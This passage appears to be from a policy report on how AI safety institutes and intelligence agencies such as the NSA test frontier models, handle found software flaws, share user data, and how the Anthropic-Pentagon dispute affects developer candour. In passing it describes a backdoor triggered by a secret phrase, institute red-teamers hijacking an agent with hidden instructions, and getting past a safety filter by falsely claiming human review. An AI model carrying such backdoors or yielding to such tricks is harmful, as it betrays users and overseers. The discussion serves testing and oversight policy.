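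The gap turned out to favour the United States. In September 1961 a new secret estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for these missiles at 10 to 25, and historians now put it at about four. Kennedy had sped up American missile programmes before that estimate. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets, who knew they were behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up. The earlier false estimate helped drive the race by making restraint much harder to defend, though American leaders also wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack.

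Supporters of intelligence work can reply that better collection corrected the error. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, supplied documents from 1961. This correction is a good reason to collect more intelligence, and so is an earlier underestimate. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably test an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949. Still, the correction came in 1961, after Kennedy had won the election and expanded the missile programme, and it did not reverse the expansion.

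A false alarm about Chinese AI could do harm much faster. President Trump's concern for America's lead over China had already delayed the June 2026 testing order, so estimates of that lead affect how carefully the government tests American models. Several groups could gain from a high estimate of Chinese progress, including agencies that want larger budgets and developers that want fewer rules. Satellites also can't count AI models as they counted missile sites, because a model is a file that fits on a few hard drives.

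### How CAISI and the agencies could help each other

CAISI could use intelligence to prepare for a model's release. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release, and NIST (2026) published the results nine days later. If an agency had told CAISI in May how large the model was and what its developers were training it to do, CAISI could have reserved suitable computers and built the right tests. It could also have measured the same skills in American models and warned hospitals which weaknesses to fix before anyone could download GLM-5.2.

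Intelligence would help even more in a search for backdoors. A company could train a model to write faulty code only when it sees a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase could run thousands of tasks without triggering the faulty code. If a source told them the phrase, or even just the type of customer the company wanted to harm, they might find the backdoor within hours.

The agency would have to share this carefully. If CAISI suddenly published a test for one obscure skill, the Chinese company might realise that someone had talked, so CAISI should include the relevant tasks in a larger set. Intelligence could also reach the American developers CAISI works closely with, and the United States has long maintained that it does not spy to give its companies an advantage. An agency can usually tell CAISI what to test without revealing how a Chinese competitor built its model.

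Analysts could in turn use test results to correct their own assessments. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. DeepSeek's published results also overstated its model's abilities. If the NSA then intercepted a message in which a Chinese engineer told a colleague that their next model equals the best American one, analysts should discount the claim as they would a press release, because the engineer may be repeating a similarly inflated score.

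Analysts could also write down a forecast of each Chinese model's performance before its release, with a probability, and compare it with CAISI's results. With seven or more companies each releasing several models a year, they would soon have dozens of comparisons. If models that analysts had called "very likely" to match the leading American models were usually six months behind, the president should know that before acting on the next forecast.

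However, a poor score for a released model is only modest evidence about an unreleased one. If such a score is half as likely when the company is close to the dangerous ability as when it is not, the 31 percent estimate should fall to about 18 percent, which is still far too high to ignore. The company may be keeping its best model private, perhaps on government orders, and only a source inside the company could reveal that.

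CAISI and the agencies would need a regular channel for this, enough cleared staff at CAISI to read the reports, and analysts who understand the tests. Section 4(e) doesn't require such a channel, but the director of national intelligence could set one up without a new law, because CAISI's mandate already includes coordinating its assessments with the intelligence agencies.

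## The NSA as both tester and user of Anthropic's Mythos

The NSA decides which American AI models are dangerously good at hacking, and it also hacks foreign networks. According to news reports since April 2026, it has used Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws in US systems and to test whether the model can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Doing both jobs gives the agency a reason to keep secret some of what it learns from testing. Its growing contact with AI companies also worries civil liberties groups, because those companies hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

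### What officials confirm and what anonymous sources add

The NSA has said very little on the record about Mythos. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but he did not say which ones it was using. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* quotes David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, as saying AI could help it "triage so much more" of what it collects. Neither official confirmed that the agency uses Mythos.

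Most of the other information comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model, but most organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. According to CPO Magazine, the NSA apparently did the same and also examined Microsoft products that federal agencies use widely. The NSA's British counterparts, by contrast, said they had access to Mythos through AISI.

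In June the Associated Press reported that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the NSA's chief said the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) said this happened during an authorised test and that no outsider had broken in. The NSA has not published an account of the test, so the public cannot tell how many systems it covered or how well they were defended.

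In early June, the *Financial Times* cited unnamed sources who said that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), the sources did not know whether the engineers helped with live operations or only adapted the model. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that neither the NSA nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed the arrangement.

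In August, *The New York Times* gave a more cautious account, summarised by Defense One. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally. It was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to the four foreign countries, which is different from using it to break into them.

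The defensive use is well supported because several newspapers learned of it separately. The NSA is also very likely interested in offensive use, but the public evidence does not show that Mythos has helped it break into any particular foreign network. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* and many other online articles repeated the claim about offensive operations, but they relied on the same *Financial Times* story and added no confirmation.

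### Why the two jobs conflict

A good argument for letting the same agency test and use a model is that people who work with Mythos every day know what it can do far better than people who see only its test scores. If the reports are right, the NSA was already using Mythos about six weeks before President Trump's June order gave the agency the leading role in testing.

Suppose an unreleased model that NSA testers are examining finds an unknown flaw in a router used by both a Chinese ministry and hundreds of American hospitals. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the hospitals will be safer but the agency will lose a way into the ministry. Before AI could find such flaws, Schneier (2014) described this choice in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*. The NSA can alert the manufacturer, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

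Early access to models makes it more tempting for the NSA to keep quiet about the flaws it finds. During the 30 days before other organisations receive the model, few people outside the government and the developer could use it to find the same flaws. The NSA also has influence over when that period ends, because it has reportedly slowed the release of some models. Once hospitals and software companies have the model, they may find and repair a flaw, so an agency that wants to keep using that flaw has a reason to prefer a longer delay. There is no evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for this purpose, but such a delay would look the same as one made for safety.

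Using Mythos could also make the NSA too lenient in testing it. If NSA operations came to depend on the model, the agency's testers might hesitate to report a problem that would make Anthropic withdraw it. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one interruption to the agency's access in June, during the dispute over export controls.

The NSA's defensive work, however, gives it a reason to disclose software flaws. American soldiers and spies use much of the same commercial software as everyone else, and the test on classified systems showed how exposed they are. In 2020 the agency told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw so that the company could fix it, and won praise for doing so, according to OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

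### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* recounts that until 2010 the NSA's director alone decided whether the agency would disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Several agencies now share the decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different departments. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

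The process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. An agency that finds one must submit a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The submission goes to a secretariat, which notifies the other agencies, and they have five working days to respond. If the agencies cannot resolve a disagreement, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which Balch & Bingham's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* describes as a group of officials from numerous agencies. These officials consider how widely people use the product, how easily someone else could find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence. An agency that is overruled can appeal to the National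 Security Council.

If the government decides to disclose a flaw, it should normally tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board must reconsider that decision within a year.

In the router example, the Department of Homeland Security could represent the hospitals' interests and the CIA those of the spies. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, also has a seat, which gives it more influence here than it has over the NSA's model tests. But the NSA would have found the flaw and would vote on it. It also acts as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The policy also has exceptions, detailed in a secret annex, for sensitive operations and agreements with partners. An agreement with an AI developer might conceivably fall under one of them.

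Few figures on the results are available. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. A former White House official told reporters that the agency had probably used many of these for spying before disclosing them, according to Lincoln Daily News. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated the following year that the NSA was keeping only dozens of flaws secret, Fortune (2016) reported. In 2023 the whole government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including 10 that it had considered in earlier years.

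A single flaw kept secret can do great harm. The NSA used one in Windows for about five years before an unknown group stole the agency's attack software and published it in 2017. North Korean hackers built that software into WannaCry, a program that forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The legal study *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites WannaCry and a similar attack, NotPetya, to illustrate the risks of keeping flaws secret.

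### Whether the process can cope with thousands

Mythos found 90 "critical" flaws and 141 "important" ones in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt. That is nearly six times as many flaws as the US government disclosed in all of 2023, and they were all in one product. Microsoft could report them to its own engineers without consulting anyone, because the process applies only to flaws that the government knows about. But an NSA team with the same model could also find thousands of flaws. The board, whose members have other jobs, would need about 42 working weeks to spend just ten minutes on each of 10,000 flaws.

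The process for deciding which flaws to keep was designed for rare discoveries that took experts months to make. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the coming surge of flaws found by AI demands a new one. Michael Daniel helped run the existing process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

One solution is to disclose every flaw automatically unless an agency asks within a few days to keep it secret. The board would then discuss only those requests. The NSA might still ask to keep hundreds of flaws secret, so Congress or the White House would probably have to limit the number.

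AI also weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret. A secret flaw is useful only until someone else finds it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders would rediscover about 6 percent of such flaws in a year, but people did most of the searching then. Two teams running the same model on the same program may well find the same flaw within days of each other, and criminals with open-weight models could soon find many of the flaws that Mythos found first. An annual review of secret flaws is therefore much too slow, and a monthly one would be safer.

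Disclosing every flaw immediately would also cause problems. A Microsoft manager described the company's engineers as already in "a mad dash" to keep up with Mythos. If the NSA sent them another thousand unranked reports, they might fix trivial flaws before the worst ones. Each repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can now build an attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The NSA could help by telling companies which flaws foreign hackers are most likely to use.

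The June order created a clearinghouse for this purpose, Gold Eagle, which opened in mid-July. The Treasury leads it and CISA helps to run it. Companies and researchers send their reports through a system at Carnegie Mellon University, where software removes duplicates and ranks the rest for human analysts. Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosing flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the university's team has too few analysts for the job. She also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target for adversaries.

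The government has said very little about how Gold Eagle will work, so companies do not know whether the NSA's hackers could read their reports of flaws before a patch is ready. Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies interested in joining to consider how liability and confidentiality rules will apply. A public promise that nobody may use a reported flaw for spying would remove one good reason not to join.

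In Britain, GCHQ runs its own process for flaws it finds. The head of the NCSC chairs a committee that oversees the decisions, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews them. This gives defenders a stronger voice than they have in Washington, although the NCSC is itself part of GCHQ.

### What developers know about their users

Testing an unreleased model does not require data about the public, because the public has not used it. To help an AI institute study how people misuse a model already on sale, however, a developer could give it three kinds of record.

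| Record | Why an institute might want it | What an intelligence agency could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts and uploaded files | To see how people get around a model's safeguards | Read private questions about health, politics or work |
| Account records, such as names, payments and internet addresses | To link several accounts to one attacker | Identify a user and trace where they have been |
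| Misuse reports, with flagged conversations and the company's suspicions | To learn what attackers are attempting | Investigate someone whom a filter flagged by mistake |

Sharing misuse reports can harm innocent people, although these reports look the safest to share because they concern people who seem to have done something wrong. Filters make mistakes, as Anthropic's nuclear filter did, and a journalist wrongly named in a misuse report could face trouble long after the company corrected the error. No published source shows that CAISI or AISI has given an intelligence agency ordinary users' conversations.

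### The limits on reuse

The NSA can also obtain conversations without an institute's help. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the programme's rules each year but does not approve individual targets. The NSA may not target Americans, but it collects their messages when they write to a targeted foreigner. Officials may then search the collection for an American's name.

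In April 2024 Congress renewed section 702 until April 2026 and tightened the rules for FBI searches. An amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212-212 tie. The same act widened the definition of a communications company to cover many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, which may well include AI developers and their data centres. Even if section 702 lapses, surveillance already under way may continue until the court's yearly approval runs out.

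Section 702 and its rules on searches do not apply to records that a company volunteers. The NSA would have to follow the procedures under Executive Order 12333 for information about Americans, but no court approves those procedures. A company that wants to protect its users might therefore prefer a formal demand, which it can challenge, to an informal request that it feels unable to refuse.

British law is stricter about large collections of personal records. If most of the people in a collection are of no interest to GCHQ, it generally needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to keep the records, which a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve. This applies even if AISI gave GCHQ the records freely. A 2024 amendment relaxed the rule for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but private conversations with a chatbot seem unlikely to qualify.

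### Who watches the agencies

Some of the American bodies that would notice misuse are weaker than they were. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews surveillance programmes and wrote two of the most detailed public reports on section 702. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and no quorum. That month he also dismissed many inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The NSA's own inspector general and the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress can still demand secret records. Democrats will run those committees from January 2027 and may ask harder questions.

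In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects GCHQ's use of its powers, a tribunal hears complaints, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the agencies' work. But AISI is not an intelligence agency, so the commissioner would normally see its data only after GCHQ had received it. The committee complained in 2023 that it had too few staff and that the Cabinet Office controlled them. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, so the committee's independence from that department is more important.

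The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects that the government has also removed written safeguards. President Biden's policy came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, for having no such framework. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the law protects many noncitizens too. The memorandum cannot cancel those rights, but its wording may influence which cases officials think they need to check. The American Civil Liberties Union has focused on secrecy, and sued the NSA in 2024 for records of how it uses AI.

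NSPM-11 forbids unlawful domestic surveillance. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, considers this a clear limit but asks who has the authority to set it. Anthropic has tried to set its own limit in its contracts, but Nguyen wants Congress to do it. His co-author, Michael Horowitz, doubts that people will trust this White House to follow a policy based on accountability (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

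Kosiba responds to such worries by saying that using AI "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" compliance with the law. That commitment is useful but hard to reconcile with the scale Imbordino hopes for. If a model searches a million messages and shows an analyst the 500 most suspicious, the analyst can check whether it was lawful to read those 500, but nobody will have checked whether the model should have searched the other 999,500, or whether it selected people because of their religion or politics.

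### Documented and feared mission creep

Intelligence data has been put to new uses before. Fusion centers created to stop terrorists later monitored peaceful protesters. FBI staff searched data collected under Section 702 for 133 people arrested in the 2020 protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to a court opinion published in 2023. The NSA's inspector general reported in 2013 that a dozen employees had deliberately misused surveillance systems over the previous decade, some to spy on romantic partners.

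Nobody has documented anything similar in AI testing. The reported use of Mythos against foreign networks isn't mission creep, because spying on foreign governments is the NSA's job. It would be if the agency obtained a model only for safety tests and then used it for operations without the developer's agreement. The *Financial Times* reports that Anthropic's engineers were present, which, if true, suggests that the company knew what the NSA was doing. There is no known case involving users' conversations, and the fear about them is based on what happened to other data and on the weakness of the rules.

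### Safeguards that could work

Separating testers from hackers would help, but the NSA is not organised that way. Imbordino's directorate, for example, works on both intelligence collection and defence. Even with separate teams, the director would receive reports from both. A simpler rule would require the NSA to bypass the equities process and tell the manufacturer about every flaw it finds while testing a developer's model. Its hackers could still use models they had obtained for that purpose to look for flaws.

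Data is easier to separate than staff. An institute could keep users' records on its own computers and answer an agency's specific questions, such as whether a known hacker's address appears in a misuse report, without handing over everyone else's conversations. The agreement should also state what each record is for and when the institute must delete it. In Britain these terms would need the force of law, because section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act lets GCHQ use what it receives for any of its functions.

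Auditors would have to see what happens to information after it leaves the testers, which the audits of the Huawei centre did not cover. For the NSA, an auditor could sample flaws from the test records and check whether and how soon the manufacturers heard about them.

Congress already receives a yearly count of the flaws that go through the equities process. Legislators could require separate figures for flaws found with AI, including how many the government disclosed, how many it kept and for how long. They could also ask how many people's records had passed from developers to intelligence agencies. Publishing these totals would reveal no flaw or target, and members could use a sudden jump in either number to decide which records to request.

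## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the candour of AI developers

An AI institute can test only the models it receives, and it often learns of a weakness from the developer. Developers may share less if they expect the information to reach agencies that spy, fight wars or award contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon gave developers reason to worry when it tried to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to allow two military uses of its model Claude. Yet Anthropic kept supplying models and warnings to the government, including the NSA, while it fought the Pentagon in court.

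### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to speak

A developer might discover, two weeks before releasing a model, that a certain kind of long conversation disables its safeguards. A full account of the problem would help an institute check the fix, but it would also reveal how the safeguards work, which competitors would want to know. Each agency that receives a copy could leak it. Confidentiality laws reduce that risk but do not eliminate it.

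The government might also use the account against the company. According to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Anthropic called the June 2026 export ban on Mythos and Fable overblown. But every other developer could see that the government might take a product off the market over a weak safeguard. A company that sells to the Pentagon may also fear losing a contract if it admits a fault.

A company's foreign customers and its employees may object to close ties with intelligence agencies and the military. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire.

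On the other hand, the NSA might tell the developer that foreign hackers are already using the same trick. Experts with security clearances can also judge dangers that a company cannot, as the nuclear specialists did for Claude. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A developer that reports a problem early and has a fix ready also has a better chance of persuading officials not to impose a ban.

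### How two limits led to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking with Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic's facilities a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

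In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without supervision, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the military should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that no supplier should have a veto. That is a serious argument, but the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

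On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

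The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Michael had just written the four-page memo justifying the designation, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party".

The dispute also disrupted civilian work. The NNSA, which had tested Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders covered the nuclear filter. Offices in the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, many of them worried about the consequences of dealing with it.

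### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue there concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had dropped its claim that the company could access a copy of Claude already running on military computers, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them publicly, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted.

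The federal appeals court in Washington, however, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only by an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had already stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that this would happen again. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

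Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The ruling did not revive the wider ban that Lin had found unlawful. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

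On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

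### What other developers could learn from the case

Several points in the government's case came from ordinary, frank exchanges between a supplier and its customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly. An Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's part in a military operation, and Michael cited the question as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Amodei had also offered to consider exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called to ask. In his memo, Michael recast this offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

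There is no public sign that the Pentagon used anything Anthropic had told CAISI or AISI. But a company lawyer who reads the record of the dispute will probably advise engineers to put fewer doubts in writing, no matter who will read them.

The two rulings could lead developers to withhold information from different audiences. If Lin is right that officials were punishing public criticism, a cautious developer would say less to newspapers but could still be frank with an institute in private, so the public would lose more information than the testers. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a safeguard that the company controls can count as the risk, so a developer might want to describe its safeguards less fully to any part of the government. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), called the ruling troubling and warned of more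 uncertainty for contractors.

Michael now also leads the Super Intelligence Force's committee on early warnings from developers. Companies may hesitate to send him their worst news because he wrote the memo against Anthropic.

### NSPM-11 section 3(b)

In June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI companies' contracts with national security agencies. Section 3(b) requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with AI companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block, weaken or secretly change an AI system on which the agencies depend. The rule also covers subcontractors. Nguyen and Horowitz note that observers largely regard it as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

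An agency head may waive the rule for up to a year if national security requires it. The memorandum gives testing arrangements and the sharing of threat intelligence as possible grounds. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense interprets the waiver as covering the NSA's use of Mythos.

The waiver keeps communication open with a company that is out of favour, but it also puts that company in a weak position. For example, a developer's engineers might find, a month before its waiver expires, that their model sometimes ignores its operators' instructions. The agency that would receive the report also decides whether to renew the waiver. CAISI's testing agreements probably fall outside section 3(b), since they are voluntary and do not supply a national security system, so the developer might prefer to tell CAISI.

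A later order could limit what Congress learns. On November 20 Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House "immediately" when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A developer with a federal contract could therefore be open with the NSA but unable to tell a congressional committee what it had said.

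### Anthropic kept cooperating

Anthropic kept talking to the government after March despite being punished, which suggests that punishment does not reliably produce silence. In April, with both lawsuits under way, it briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos before giving the model to anyone outside the company. It then gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. Defense One reports that the NSA obtained "carveouts" that let it use the company's models despite the dispute. From the summer onwards, Anthropic was also among the developers that warned the NSA and CAISI about AI's progress towards breaking encryption. According to Gold, Trump eventually told Axios that he no longer saw the company as a threat.

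Lin treated the government's part in this cooperation as evidence against the designation, because officials who truly feared sabotage would not have sought help with sensitive systems. Anthropic's reasons for cooperating are harder to interpret. It had built its reputation on warning about AI, so silence about Mythos would have been out of character and might have been dangerous. It also needed officials' goodwill, first to settle the contract dispute and then to get the export ban lifted. A company with less interest in safety, or less to gain from the White House, might have acted differently.

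The known disclosures also provide little evidence of what Anthropic may have withheld. It could have told the NSA about encryption, where the danger was impossible to ignore, and left out smaller problems that would have embarrassed it. A punished company may still tell the government less, although the disclosures disprove the simpler prediction that it would tell the government nothing.

### What openness produced in 2025

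Developers were already sharing a great deal before the dispute. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. CAISI had discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

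AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect Claude, along with documents explaining them. The testers found that they could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Another of their attacks worked on so many different questions that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards.

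Testers could hardly have found all this from outside, so the companies must have been fairly candid. Both institutes had ties to security agencies at the time. CAISI had been working with the NSA in the TRAINS Taskforce since late 2024, and GCHQ's director had advised AISI's predecessor. Such ties do not rule out candour when a civilian body runs the tests and the developer gets useful results back. But the accounts came from the companies, which had little reason to publicise anything they had refused to share.

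Developers can also hold back for purely commercial reasons, and a company in a hurry may treat early testing as optional. Google confirmed to *Time* magazine in 2025 that it had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public.

Gold reports that much of the industry thinks CAISI should be its natural contact in government, because of its technical skill and existing agreements. That is weak evidence that companies would be candid with it, because they might prefer CAISI for its lack of power. It has only about 30 staff and cannot give orders. The White House also told it to stay out of meetings between agencies, so a developer that confided in CAISI could not be sure the warning would reach anyone able to act.

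### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation has a long record of how people behave when they can report mistakes to someone other than their regulator. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning TWA's pilots.

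The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore paid NASA to receive and analyse the reports, and the new system opened in April 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

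The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and has recently received more than 8,000 a month, or roughly 100,000 a year. The growth is not all due to trust in NASA, because air traffic also increased, electronic forms made reporting easier, and many reports now arrive through airlines' own safety programmes, in which the FAA takes part. That last change suggests that pilots will accept a regulator's involvement once they have seen the protections work. The FAA ran its own scheme for less than a year, which is too short for a clean comparison with NASA's.

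Like NASA, CAISI has no power to punish, but NASA is separate from the FAA, whereas CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary, as do the officials who imposed the June export ban. Anonymity would also fail in AI, because only about five American developers make the most capable models, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States, and a description of a safeguard would often identify its owner. Developers would need something closer to the pilots' ten-day rule, such as a public promise that the government will not restrict a model solely because of a flaw that its maker promptly reported and is repairing. The government would have to keep its power to act when the danger is too great to wait for the repair.

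### The decline of automated cyber warnings

Legal protection may not be enough to persuade companies to share information. In 2016 DHS opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which computers exchange threat indicators such as the addresses of malicious servers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave legal protection to companies that contributed. Yet Nextgov reported that by mid-2018 only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators, while well over a hundred had signed up to receive them.

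The DHS inspector general found in 2024 that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. Much of that fall occurred because one federal partner stopped contributing over security concerns about the connection. The inspector general also criticised the lack of outreach to keep and recruit participants. A later review recorded a recovery in 2024 that depended heavily on a few contributors.

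These figures show that a system with good legal protection can still fail if members get little they can use, but not that companies were afraid of spies. They also show that one large contributor can make the total almost meaningless as a measure of openness. If one member supplies 9,000 of 10,000 indicators and leaves, the total drops by 90 percent even though the other members are as open as before. AI testing is even more concentrated, so a single developer's withdrawal would matter far more than any average.

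The 2025 tests were much more useful to developers than a list of addresses. OpenAI learned how an attacker could take over its product, so it could fix the flaw the next day. If the NSA takes a company's model and returns only a secret label, the company learns less and has less reason to volunteer anything next time.

### How to measure candour

Nobody has published figures showing whether developers became less open when the NSA took the lead in June 2026. CAISI and AISI could both track three simple measures.

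| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notification | Days from when a developer's staff confirm a serious problem to when they tell the institute | Staff may put off "confirming" it |
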